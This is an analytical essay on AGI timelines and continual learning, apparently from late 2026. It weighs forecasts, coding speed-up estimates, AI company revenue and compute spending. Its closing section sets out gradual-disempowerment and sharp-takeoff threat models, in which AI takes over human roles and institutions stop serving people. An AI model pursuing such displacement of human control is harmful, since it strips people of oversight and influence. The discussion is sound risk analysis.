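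Patel also expected the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. He didn't think the supply of chips, power and money could sustain that growth beyond the end of the decade. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. If the chance in the illustration fell from 10% to 5% a year after year five, the median wait would rise to about eight years, and the wait would exceed ten years in 46% of cases.

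Other dated forecasts are hard to compare because people are forecasting different things. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy expected that fixing all the problems with AI agents, including their inability to keep learning, would take about a decade. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz expected that notes and context would be more than good enough, and that this would be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from October 2025, is closer to the sudden unlock view because it says a breakthrough is needed, though possibly one no bigger than o1-preview.

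*Perspectives on continual learning* also reports a small survey of AI safety researchers. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. One of the five gave 40%, but would have given 65% for working prototypes that were too expensive or unreliable for wide use. Widespread deployment can therefore come well after a breakthrough. The answers ranged over 70 percentage points, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of any particular date.

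### Patel changes his mind

As of November 2026, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would soon equal the best human experts in every field.

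In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks it is naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his view of Kokotajlo's premise, that AI can automate research before it learns as people do.

Kokotajlo still expects very capable AI soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, and his median for full automation is 2040. If the two milestones were the same, Erdil's numbers would imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year after that. This resembles the distribution Patel described in 2025, with a few years of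 high probability followed by a long tail. However, full automation is probably harder to achieve, so part of the drop comes from the change of milestone.

### Whether a poor learner could find the method

Patel used to doubt that an AI system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. AI companies were spending money to train models in office skills, which a top AI researcher doesn't need, and he took this as a sign that they didn't expect such a discovery either. But they may just have wanted to please customers in the meantime.

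Kokotajlo replied with a rough estimate of how much such systems could achieve just by speeding up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, 5 to 15 years of work would remain after five years. If AI could by then do almost all the coding and help with the experiments, the remaining work might take one to three years, for a total of six to eight.

A fivefold speed-up helps only if ordinary research is making progress. In June 2026, Patel wrote that it wasn't clear how much the sample efficiency of training had improved over the past few years, since most progress had come from more and better data. If it has barely improved, improving five times as fast would still achieve little. But people found methods such as self-distillation and grafting through ordinary experiments, often on small models, and automated researchers could run many more of these.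 Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the missing method is a better version of these methods than if it requires an idea that no series of such experiments would lead to.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) states Patel's doubt more precisely. It considers the point at which a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. At that point, AI would probably still need far more data than a person to learn something new. It would be good at research largely because people had written millions of posts and tutorials, and a great deal of code, about existing methods. No such material would exist for a method the AI had just invented. Adding a few AI-written papers to the training data wouldn't fix this, because an AI that needs so much data can't learn much from a few papers. So the AI might fall back below human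 level on its own discoveries.

Forethought calls this problem a paradigm tax. Companies could address it by having AI generate many examples that use the new method, or by improving training or in-context learning. A second problem is data quality. Developers can now improve it by paying experts to show how they work, but beyond human level there are no experts to copy.

Forethought would be surprised if these delays made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that progress would still accelerate, because the delays lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months might take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, but each would still be faster than the last. This seems right if the proportion really is constant. If each new method were harder to learn than the last, the proportion would grow until someone found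 a way to eliminate the delays permanently. Forethought also thinks that limited compute, which it classes as a separate problem from data, could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone. Some algorithmic advances work better with larger training runs, and compute would grow slowly during such an explosion.

AGI dates may depend more on what happens before the intelligence explosion than on how long it lasts. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent, so companies might have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's work. Doubling the length of a one-year explosion adds one year, but the delay before it starts could be much longer if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps generalising poorly.

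Forethought expects that after the explosion, AI will learn from real-world experience at least as efficiently as people do. Learning methods transfer well between fields even though trained models don't. AlphaZero's method, for example, worked for both chess and Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year. On this view, AGI needs human-level learning, but automated research supplies it, so the date of AGI depends mainly on when research is automated.

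### How much AI already speeds up research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tries to measure this. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the group began forecasting the milestone from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

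Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up work vary a lot. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Greenblatt put the speed-up for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7 times. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of four times for coding. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times.

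He assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The wait is then

months = doubling time × log₂ [ (20 − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1) ]

With a present uplift of 2, this gives 21 months, or about May 2028. With METR's upper figure of 1.2, it gives 33 months, or about May 2029. The doubling time affects the date more than the uplift does. If the doubling time were ten months, the May 2028 date would move to early 2030.

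The evidence for the doubling time is thin. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't quite comparable. Employees may also overrate the help they get, as the developers in the 2025 study did. The AI Futures Project adjusts the estimate to 3.5 months, partly because the later survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses five months, in deference to colleagues who think progress is slower.

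Coding is also only part of research. If it takes half of a project's time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster, well short of the fivefold speed-up in Kokotajlo's reply to Patel. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says everyone agrees that automating research takes other skills too. Some people expect automated coding to help AI acquire those skills quickly, or expect AI to learn them from the same training that teaches it to code. Early, unpublished results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging which research ideas will work, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

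Patel claims that AI is already speeding up progress dramatically, based partly on newer evidence from METR. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic after spending three months inside the company. A speed-up of the whole research process would support Kokotajlo's premise better than faster coding would.

### Early versions and the years to 2028

Even if a company releases a working form of continual learning soon, AGI might not come any sooner. Vladimir Nesov considers forecasts in which AGI doesn't arrive between 2026 and 2028. He thinks adding an early form of continual learning wouldn't change that if it only adapts a model shallowly to its workplace.

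Shallow learning could still bring AGI closer later on. Nesov expects it to increase the use of AI and help pay for training systems that draw more than five gigawatts by 2028 to 2030. Companies could then try methods that are too expensive now, such as using reinforcement learning to make models better at predicting ordinary text. Revenue from better products would pay for more compute and partly offset the slowdown Patel expected after 2030, though money can't quickly fix a shortage of chips or power.

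He assumes that shallow learning does little to speed up AI research. That could be wrong, because an agent that remembered every experiment its team had tried would be more useful than one that had to read the records each morning. But the effect by 2028 might still be small. In the earlier illustration, if AI began to help with research after year two instead of year three, the median would come only about eight months earlier.

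### What current forecasts assume about learning

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. A comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before about early 2029. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it.

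The August update doesn't treat learning on the job as a separate requirement. The group extends trends in coding uplift, revenue and task length, and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In effect, this is a forecast for the gradual path, in which learning improves along with everything else or automated researchers develop it in time. If AGI needed a breakthrough that nobody had made, all three trends could continue up to an automated coder without showing that a delay would follow. Lifland lengthens his own forecast partly because data might be a bigger obstacle than the model assumes.

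Forecasting panels give later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To meet the institute's standard for AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. People that good have usually spent years learning on the job, so the AI would have to match the results of that learning, however it does so. The median dates don't show whether the experts consider learning the main obstacle.

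On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts in late July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second happens to match Patel's old date for learning on the job. We can't tell from these dates what the forecasters assume about learning either, since someone could have chosen 2032 whether they expected steady improvement or a breakthrough.

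### Long tasks with frozen weights

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at about four minutes for GPT-4 and three and a half hours for GPT-5. In spring 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

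This is evidence against the need for weight updates. A person learns a lot during a 16-hour task, such as how the code is organised and why the first attempts failed. Models now do much of this learning in the context window, without changing their weights. Two-day projects turned out not to require weight updates, and two-month projects may not either. Six months of full-time work is 1,040 hours, or 65 times the 16-hour figure. Reaching that would take six more doublings. At a recent pace of about four months per doubling, that would happen around spring 2028.

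But a six-month task isn't the same as six months in a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model never needs what it learned on one task to do the next. Six months in a job is more like doing 65 two-day tasks for the same people, and the last ones should go much better because of what the worker learned on the first ones. A model could start out succeeding at half of those tasks and still be succeeding at only half after six months. Relatedly, the AI Futures Project can't tell what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

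Long task horizons are also stronger evidence against the need for weight updates than against the need for continual learning, which can happen within a context window. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* similarly accepts that major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning, but finds a strong case that some parts of continual learning need weight updates, because models handle large amounts of interrelated material badly in context. Its main example is AI research, where agents collectively gain experience much faster than any person does, but nothing has yet made them as good at a whole research project as a capable human with years of practice.

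## What each path implies for AI revenue and economic output

AI companies could earn a great deal before any AI learns a job the way a person does. Their revenue until then depends on how much paid work AI can do without that ability. The gradual path and the sudden unlock could lead to AGI in the same year and still imply very different revenues before that year.

### A simple model of AI revenue

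A rough model of the industry's revenue in one year is

revenue = W × s × c

where W is the world's wage bill for knowledge work, s is the share of that work AI can do, and c is the share of the work's value that AI companies collect. Suppose W is $30 trillion and c is 20%. Revenue is then $300 billion when s is 5%, $1.5 trillion when it is 25%, and $4.8 trillion when it is 80%.

The $30 trillion figure for W is rough. In his interview with Amodei, Patel put all human wages at more than $50 trillion, and he has written elsewhere that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. As a check, Hürriyet Daily News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* (2024) reports that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, equated 1.6 percentage points of world income with $2.4 trillion a year, which implies a total of $150 trillion. World output at market exchange rates was only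 about $110 trillion in 2024, so the agency probably adjusted for price differences between countries. If workers receive about half of income, they earn $55 trillion at market rates. Knowledge workers would need more than half of that to reach $30 trillion, which seems a little high even though they earn more than average. If W were $20 trillion, every revenue figure from the model would be a third lower.

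On the gradual path, s rises every year. On the sudden path, it rises to a ceiling, stays there until someone finds the missing method, and then jumps. In the invented example below, AI can do 80% of knowledge work by 2032 on both paths.

| Year | Gradual path: share AI can do | Gradual path: revenue | Sudden path: share AI can do | Sudden path: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | $120 billion | 2% | $120 billion |
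| 2027 | 4% | $220 billion | 4% | $220 billion |
| 2028 | 7% | $410 billion | 5% | $300 billion |
| 2029 | 13% | $760 billion | 5% | $300 billion |
| 2030 | 23% | $1.4 trillion | 5% | $300 billion |
| 2031 | 43% | $2.6 trillion | 5% | $300 billion |
| 2032 | 80% | $4.8 trillion | 80% | $4.8 trillion |

From 2026 to 2031, the industry earns about $5.5 trillion on the gradual path and $1.5 trillion on the sudden one.

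Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects something like the sudden path. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the lack of continual learning looks like a limitation that holds until someone discovers a "magic trick", as happened with reasoning. If so, investors could infer very little about the fifth year from four flat years.

### Prices and new kinds of work

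If competition forces prices down, AI companies will collect less than 20% of the value of the work AI does (c). If c fell to 4% while the share of work done by AI (s) rose from 5% to 25%, revenue would stay at $300 billion even though AI was doing five times as much work. Customers would keep nearly all the benefit, so low AI revenue doesn't necessarily mean a small economic effect.

AI prices are already falling. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recent growth partly to aggressive price cuts. In October 2026, OpenAI released a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

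Amodei doesn't expect competition to eliminate profits. He told Patel that the high cost of entry would leave three or four companies, as in cloud computing, and that their models differ more than cloud services do. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel replies that cloud companies earn high margins because customers find it expensive to leave, whereas anyone can start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. He expects continual learning to create switching costs for AI too, so an unlock could raise c as well as s. With c at 30%, doing 80% of knowledge work would bring in $7.2 trillion.

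W will change too, because it measures work at today's wages. If AI does a task for a tenth of the price, total spending on the task depends on how much more of it people buy. With a constant price elasticity of demand *e*,

new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

Spending falls by about two-thirds if *e* is 0.5 and roughly triples if *e* is 1.5. The value is probably closer to 0.5 for tax returns, since people don't file more of them when the price falls, and may be closer to 1.5 for software.

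AI can also do work that nobody pays for now. Amodei gives the example of a model telling a drug company how to rearrange a molecule. He thinks that advice could be worth tens of millions of dollars, while advice to restart a computer might be worth a few cents. He also expects software engineers to take on new tasks, such as managing AI, when AI can do all their present work. He pointed out that AI writing 90% of a company's code is very different from the company needing 90% fewer engineers. Both effects make wages a poor guide to revenue once s is large, but the wage-based model is still useful for judging how far away AGI-level revenue is.

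### How far revenue was from AGI

In June 2025, Patel guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, which puts a ceiling on s for the models of that time. That ceiling is high enough that AI companies could earn up to $1.5 trillion a year if pay disappeared in proportion to jobs and c were 20%.

In December 2025, Patel argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it were AGI. He said AI companies' revenue was too low by a factor of roughly 10,000 because models were nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

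The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Amodei gave $9–10 billion for Anthropic. The two figures add up to about $30 billion, or a thousandth of W.

| | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
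|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $9–10 billion | About $68 billion |
| Both | About $30 billion | About $118 billion |
| Knowledge-work wages as a multiple of both | 1,000 | 250 |
| $4.8 trillion as a multiple of both | 160 | 41 |

The last row is a fairer measure, because AI companies wouldn't collect the whole wage bill even if AI could do all the work. By that measure, AI revenue in late 2025 was a little over two orders of magnitude short.

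The 2026 figures vary in quality. Anthropic's is four times the third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion that it reported before its planned stock-market listing. The figure of $10 billion for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI gave investors the $50 billion run rate in September, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The article also explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Adding the two companies' figures therefore mixes different measures. Much of OpenAI's revenue also comes from consumers, not from employers replacing labour.

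Late that month, Mills's Axios report *Scoop* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a higher run rate of nearly $70 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the quarterly revenue, because a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in one month, which would leave only $4.2 billion for July and August combined. The sources may have been counting signed contracts that hadn't yet produced revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion two months later, and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

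In the same December essay, Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Revenue has grown faster than he expected. The two companies are more than halfway to $200 billion, and most of their models still don't learn from use. This counts against the idea that frozen models would earn little, but it doesn't show whether they could earn trillions.

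Growth may be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn, which would fit a ceiling on what present models can do, but two months is a short time, and price cuts or lost customers could also explain it. As revenue grows, it rules out any ceiling below the level it has reached. Someone who expects a sudden unlock should therefore predict roughly where revenue will stall.

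### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

The model assumes employers use AI for everything it can do. To drop that assumption, let *a* be the share of suitable work for which they actually use it:

revenue = W × s × *a* × c

At $118 billion in revenue, s × *a*, the share of knowledge work AI can do times the fraction of that work employers use it for, is about 2%. AI could be able to do 2% of knowledge work, with employers using it for all of that work, or 20%, with employers using it for a tenth. In the first case, revenue can't grow much until AI improves, while in the second it could grow tenfold without any new abilities.

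Patel thinks missing abilities explain most of the gap, and calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", meaning an excuse. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AGI could do so the same way. Patel adds that companies hire people all the time, and that AI workers at that level would be easier to hire than people.

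Even skilled immigrants face obstacles unrelated to ability, such as the requalification that doctors trained abroad usually need before treating patients. An immigrant also fills a single existing job, whereas an employer may have to redesign a whole department to get the most from AI. But Byrnes's comparison of AI to immigrants is still a good reason to doubt that adoption would take decades. If AI could do nearly any office job, it could start new companies when existing ones were slow to adopt it.

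Amodei, who agrees that present models aren't AGI, has better evidence for a delay. He told Patel that a developer at a large company could start using Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months earlier. Large companies first have to get legal and security approval, justify the expense, and plan the rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both are buying the same product, so the AI's abilities can't explain the difference.

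However, a delay of months explains only part of the gap. The two companies' combined revenue roughly quadrupled in a year. At that rate, if every customer adopted AI six months late, revenue would be half as high. For *a* to be as low as 10%, the average delay would have to be about 20 months.

A similar disagreement arose in spring 2026 in the comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts. Eli Lifland argued that stories about companies struggling to integrate AI deserve little weight because such fast revenue growth shows that many are succeeding. Steve Newman, the newsletter's author, replied that revenue was extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as capable as benchmark scores imply. He thought integration problems and weaknesses that benchmarks miss could both explain the shortfall.

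Surveys from 2026 show AI adoption growing more slowly than spending. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 3.6-fold in two quarters. New customers alone probably can't explain that growth, which suggests that existing ones are using AI much more heavily. The Census question covers only whether a firm uses AI, so it doesn't measure heavier use.

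McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results fit either of two explanations. Patel could say that the agents aren't good enough to replace employees, while someone who blames slow adoption could say that companies pay for AI now and save money only after they reorganise.

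A study of programmers is more informative because they already have the tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work:

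1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The remaining work includes deciding what to build, checking it and getting colleagues to agree. Some of this needs the local knowledge that Patel says current AI can't acquire, and some needs managers to change how their teams work. The lack of extra downloads suggests that people may not want much more software, a further limit that neither side's explanation covers.

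So adoption delays probably account for only about a factor of two, at least in programming. A better test would follow companies that used the same AI model for a year. If their gains kept growing over that year, reorganisation would be the likely cause. If the gains came mainly when a better model arrived, the limit was more likely the older model's missing abilities.

### Paying for computing power in advance

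Companies have to pay for data centres long before they know how much customers will spend. Amodei says it takes a year or two to build or reserve one. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet later increased their planned spending.

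The $725 billion in spending is about six times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate, but that comparison exaggerates the risk because the equipment lasts for several years and also runs search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Spread over five years, the spending is $145 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. The danger is that companies will keep increasing spending before revenue catches up.

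Amodei illustrated the risk to Patel with Anthropic's own growth. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could reserve $1 trillion of computing power a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years. But he says that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion by the end of 2027, and the plan could fail even if revenue reached $1 trillion one year late.

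Anthropic's revenue has stayed close to the first step of that example. If quarterly revenue grew another 47% in the fourth quarter, it would reach about $25 billion, or $100 billion at an annual rate. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. He chose to buy less computing capacity than tenfold growth would require, because he was less sure how quickly customers would pay for very capable AI than how quickly Anthropic could build it. He thought the delay between the two could be one or two years and wouldn't quite rule out five.

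His simplified model of an AI company shows how far revenue can fall below expectations before the company loses money. The company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and uses half of it to train new models. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If revenue is 20% lower than expected, the profit shrinks to $20 billion. If it is a third lower, the profit disappears. OpenAI has no profit to absorb such a shortfall. PYMNTS reports that it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million.

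On the gradual path, a company can adjust its orders for computing power each year as revenue comes in. In the example at the start, revenue grows 85% a year, so a company that buys a year too early gets about 54% of the revenue it expected. That would be a heavy loss, but a company with enough savings could survive it and would soon have customers for that computing power.

A bet on an unlock is much riskier. With a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year, there is a 59% chance that none comes during a five-year contract. If the industry bought enough computing power for $4.8 trillion of annual revenue, it would spend $3.2 trillion a year at the ratio in Amodei's model. If revenue stayed at $300 billion, the industry would lose $2.9 trillion every year it waited, and investors would run out of money even if they were right that the breakthrough was coming.

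Buying too little computing power is also costly, because an unlock would bring more demand than existing data centres could serve. The company in Amodei's model could double the customers it serves by stopping training, but it would need more data centres to serve any more than that. Amodei says the industry's computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, companies could raise revenue 16-fold, from $300 billion to $4.8 trillion, by pausing training to double it and building data centres for about two years to gain the remaining factor of eight. Revenue could rise faster if customers paid more for each hour of computing, which they probably would for AI that learned like a person. Still, a sudden jump in ability might lead to a fast but gradual rise in revenue.

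Continual learning could also make AI companies' computing power more useful. Patel says 30–50% of a company's computing power goes to serving customers and currently does nothing to improve the model. If the model learned from that work, some of its training could come from computing that customers had already paid for.

Amodei's own projection for the industry requires very fast progress. He estimated in his head that it would have about 300 gigawatts of data centres in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10–15 billion a year, or $3–4.5 trillion a year in total. If W is $30 trillion and c is 20%, AI would have to do 50–75% of knowledge work to cover that cost. Neither path in the earlier example gets close to that by 2029.

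### Forecasts to 2030

Amodei found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners arrives that year, and revenue takes another two years to reach the trillions.

| Forecast | Growth needed from $118 billion | What it assumes about learning |
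|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2025: hundreds of billions by 2030 | 43% a year to reach $500 billion by the end of 2030 | Significant progress on continual learning, but still short of a person |
| Amodei, February 2026: trillions before 2030 | 2.6-fold a year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029 | Broad training and long context windows may be enough |

Both forecasts allow for much slower growth than the fourfold increase of the past year. They differ most in their assumptions about frozen models. Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions even if nobody solves continual learning. In the model, $2 trillion requires AI to do a third of knowledge work, while Patel's upper limit for mid-2025 models was a quarter. Models have improved since then, so these views are closer than they appear from the forecasts. Patel also made his forecast before he shifted towards expecting superintelligence by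 2030, and he might now give a higher one.

AI revenue is already ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's leading company reaches a run rate of $55 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. This growth happened without the better learning method that the scenario places in 2027, so it is weak evidence that the method will arrive on schedule.

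### Economic output

Revenue measures what AI companies earn, while output measures what the whole economy produces. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work it takes over by the average cost saving. He assumes that AI can help with about 20% of tasks in the United States and that companies will find it worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, productivity rises by only 0.66% over the decade.

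Acemoglu then lowers this estimate to less than 0.53%, for a reason similar to Patel's. Early studies of AI at work mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has no clear measure of success to learn from. He therefore assumes that AI stays poor at the kind of learning that a sudden unlock would provide. His estimate of how much work AI would take over may also be too low now, since it predates reasoning models and coding agents.

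A larger change needs a model that allows for bottlenecks, because cheap office work doesn't build houses. Knowledge workers earn about 27% of world output if W is $30 trillion. Suppose AI makes the share s of their work practically unlimited, everything else stays fixed, and the economy can only partly substitute one kind of work for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Then

output = old output ÷ (1 − 0.27 × s)

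| Share of knowledge work AI can do | AI revenue | Rise in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 billion | 1% |
| 25% | $1.5 trillion | 7% |
| 80% | $4.8 trillion | 28% |
| 100% | $6 trillion | 37% |

If s rose from 2% to 80% over six years, as on the gradual path, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. If s jumped from 5% to 80% and employers took two years to adopt the new AI, it would add about 12 points a year for those two years. The final level is the same in both cases, but workers and governments would have much less time to adjust after an unlock.

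Amodei told Patel that very capable AI might bring growth of 10–20% a year. In this model, unlimited knowledge work could sustain that growth for only about two to three years before other inputs limited it. Growth could continue if AI also did physical work or made research much faster. Amodei expects both, and thinks robotics would add only another year or two to the time customers need to adopt AI. He doesn't think robots require human-like learning, since training in many simulated environments might be enough. He worries more that growth could be very uneven, perhaps 50% a year around Silicon Valley and not much above its present rate elsewhere.

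## Gradual disempowerment and sharp takeoff under each path

If AI comes to do most knowledge work, people could lose not only wages but also the influence they have because workers can strike, governments depend on taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence little by little as AI took over their roles, without any AI system seizing power. An older worry is a sharp takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, leaving no time to correct mistakes. Either outcome could follow from gradual progress in continual learning or from a sudden unlock.

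### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument for gradual disempowerment has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary, because these institutions run on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
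4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in the others.
6. In the end, people can't command enough resources to shape their future, and perhaps not enough to survive.

The economy depends on people as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because employers need their work. If AI did the work, less money would go to people, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. The change could begin before AI can do a job, since few people will spend years training for a profession they expect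 AI to take over.

People might not notice their loss of control if they were getting richer. Suppose people control all spending at the start, and their spending then grows 3% a year while the whole economy grows 10%, with AI directing the rest. After 20 years, people would be spending 81% more than before but would control only 27% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

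Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them. A community that adopted a sufficiently destructive ideology tended to fail, and the ideology usually disappeared with it. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an ideology could do far more harm and still spread.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. That need has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and if AI also ran its police, no officer could refuse an order to break up a protest.

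Using one institution to repair another could make things worse. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely for money on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

### Whether everyone would lose influence

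The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that they will still own companies and computers, and that AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could cheaply create more of them, which would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. Most of the income would therefore still go to people, though very unequally, because only a small fraction own much capital.

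Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned the old economy's assets when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Living only on capital is also riskier than living on wages, since someone who loses their savings today can go back to work.

People could also own wealth in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king can't decide how to spend it. Defenders of the argument use this as a precedent for owners who slowly lose control to the institutions that serve them. It isn't a very good precedent, because Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. The comparison suits a violent takeover at least as well.

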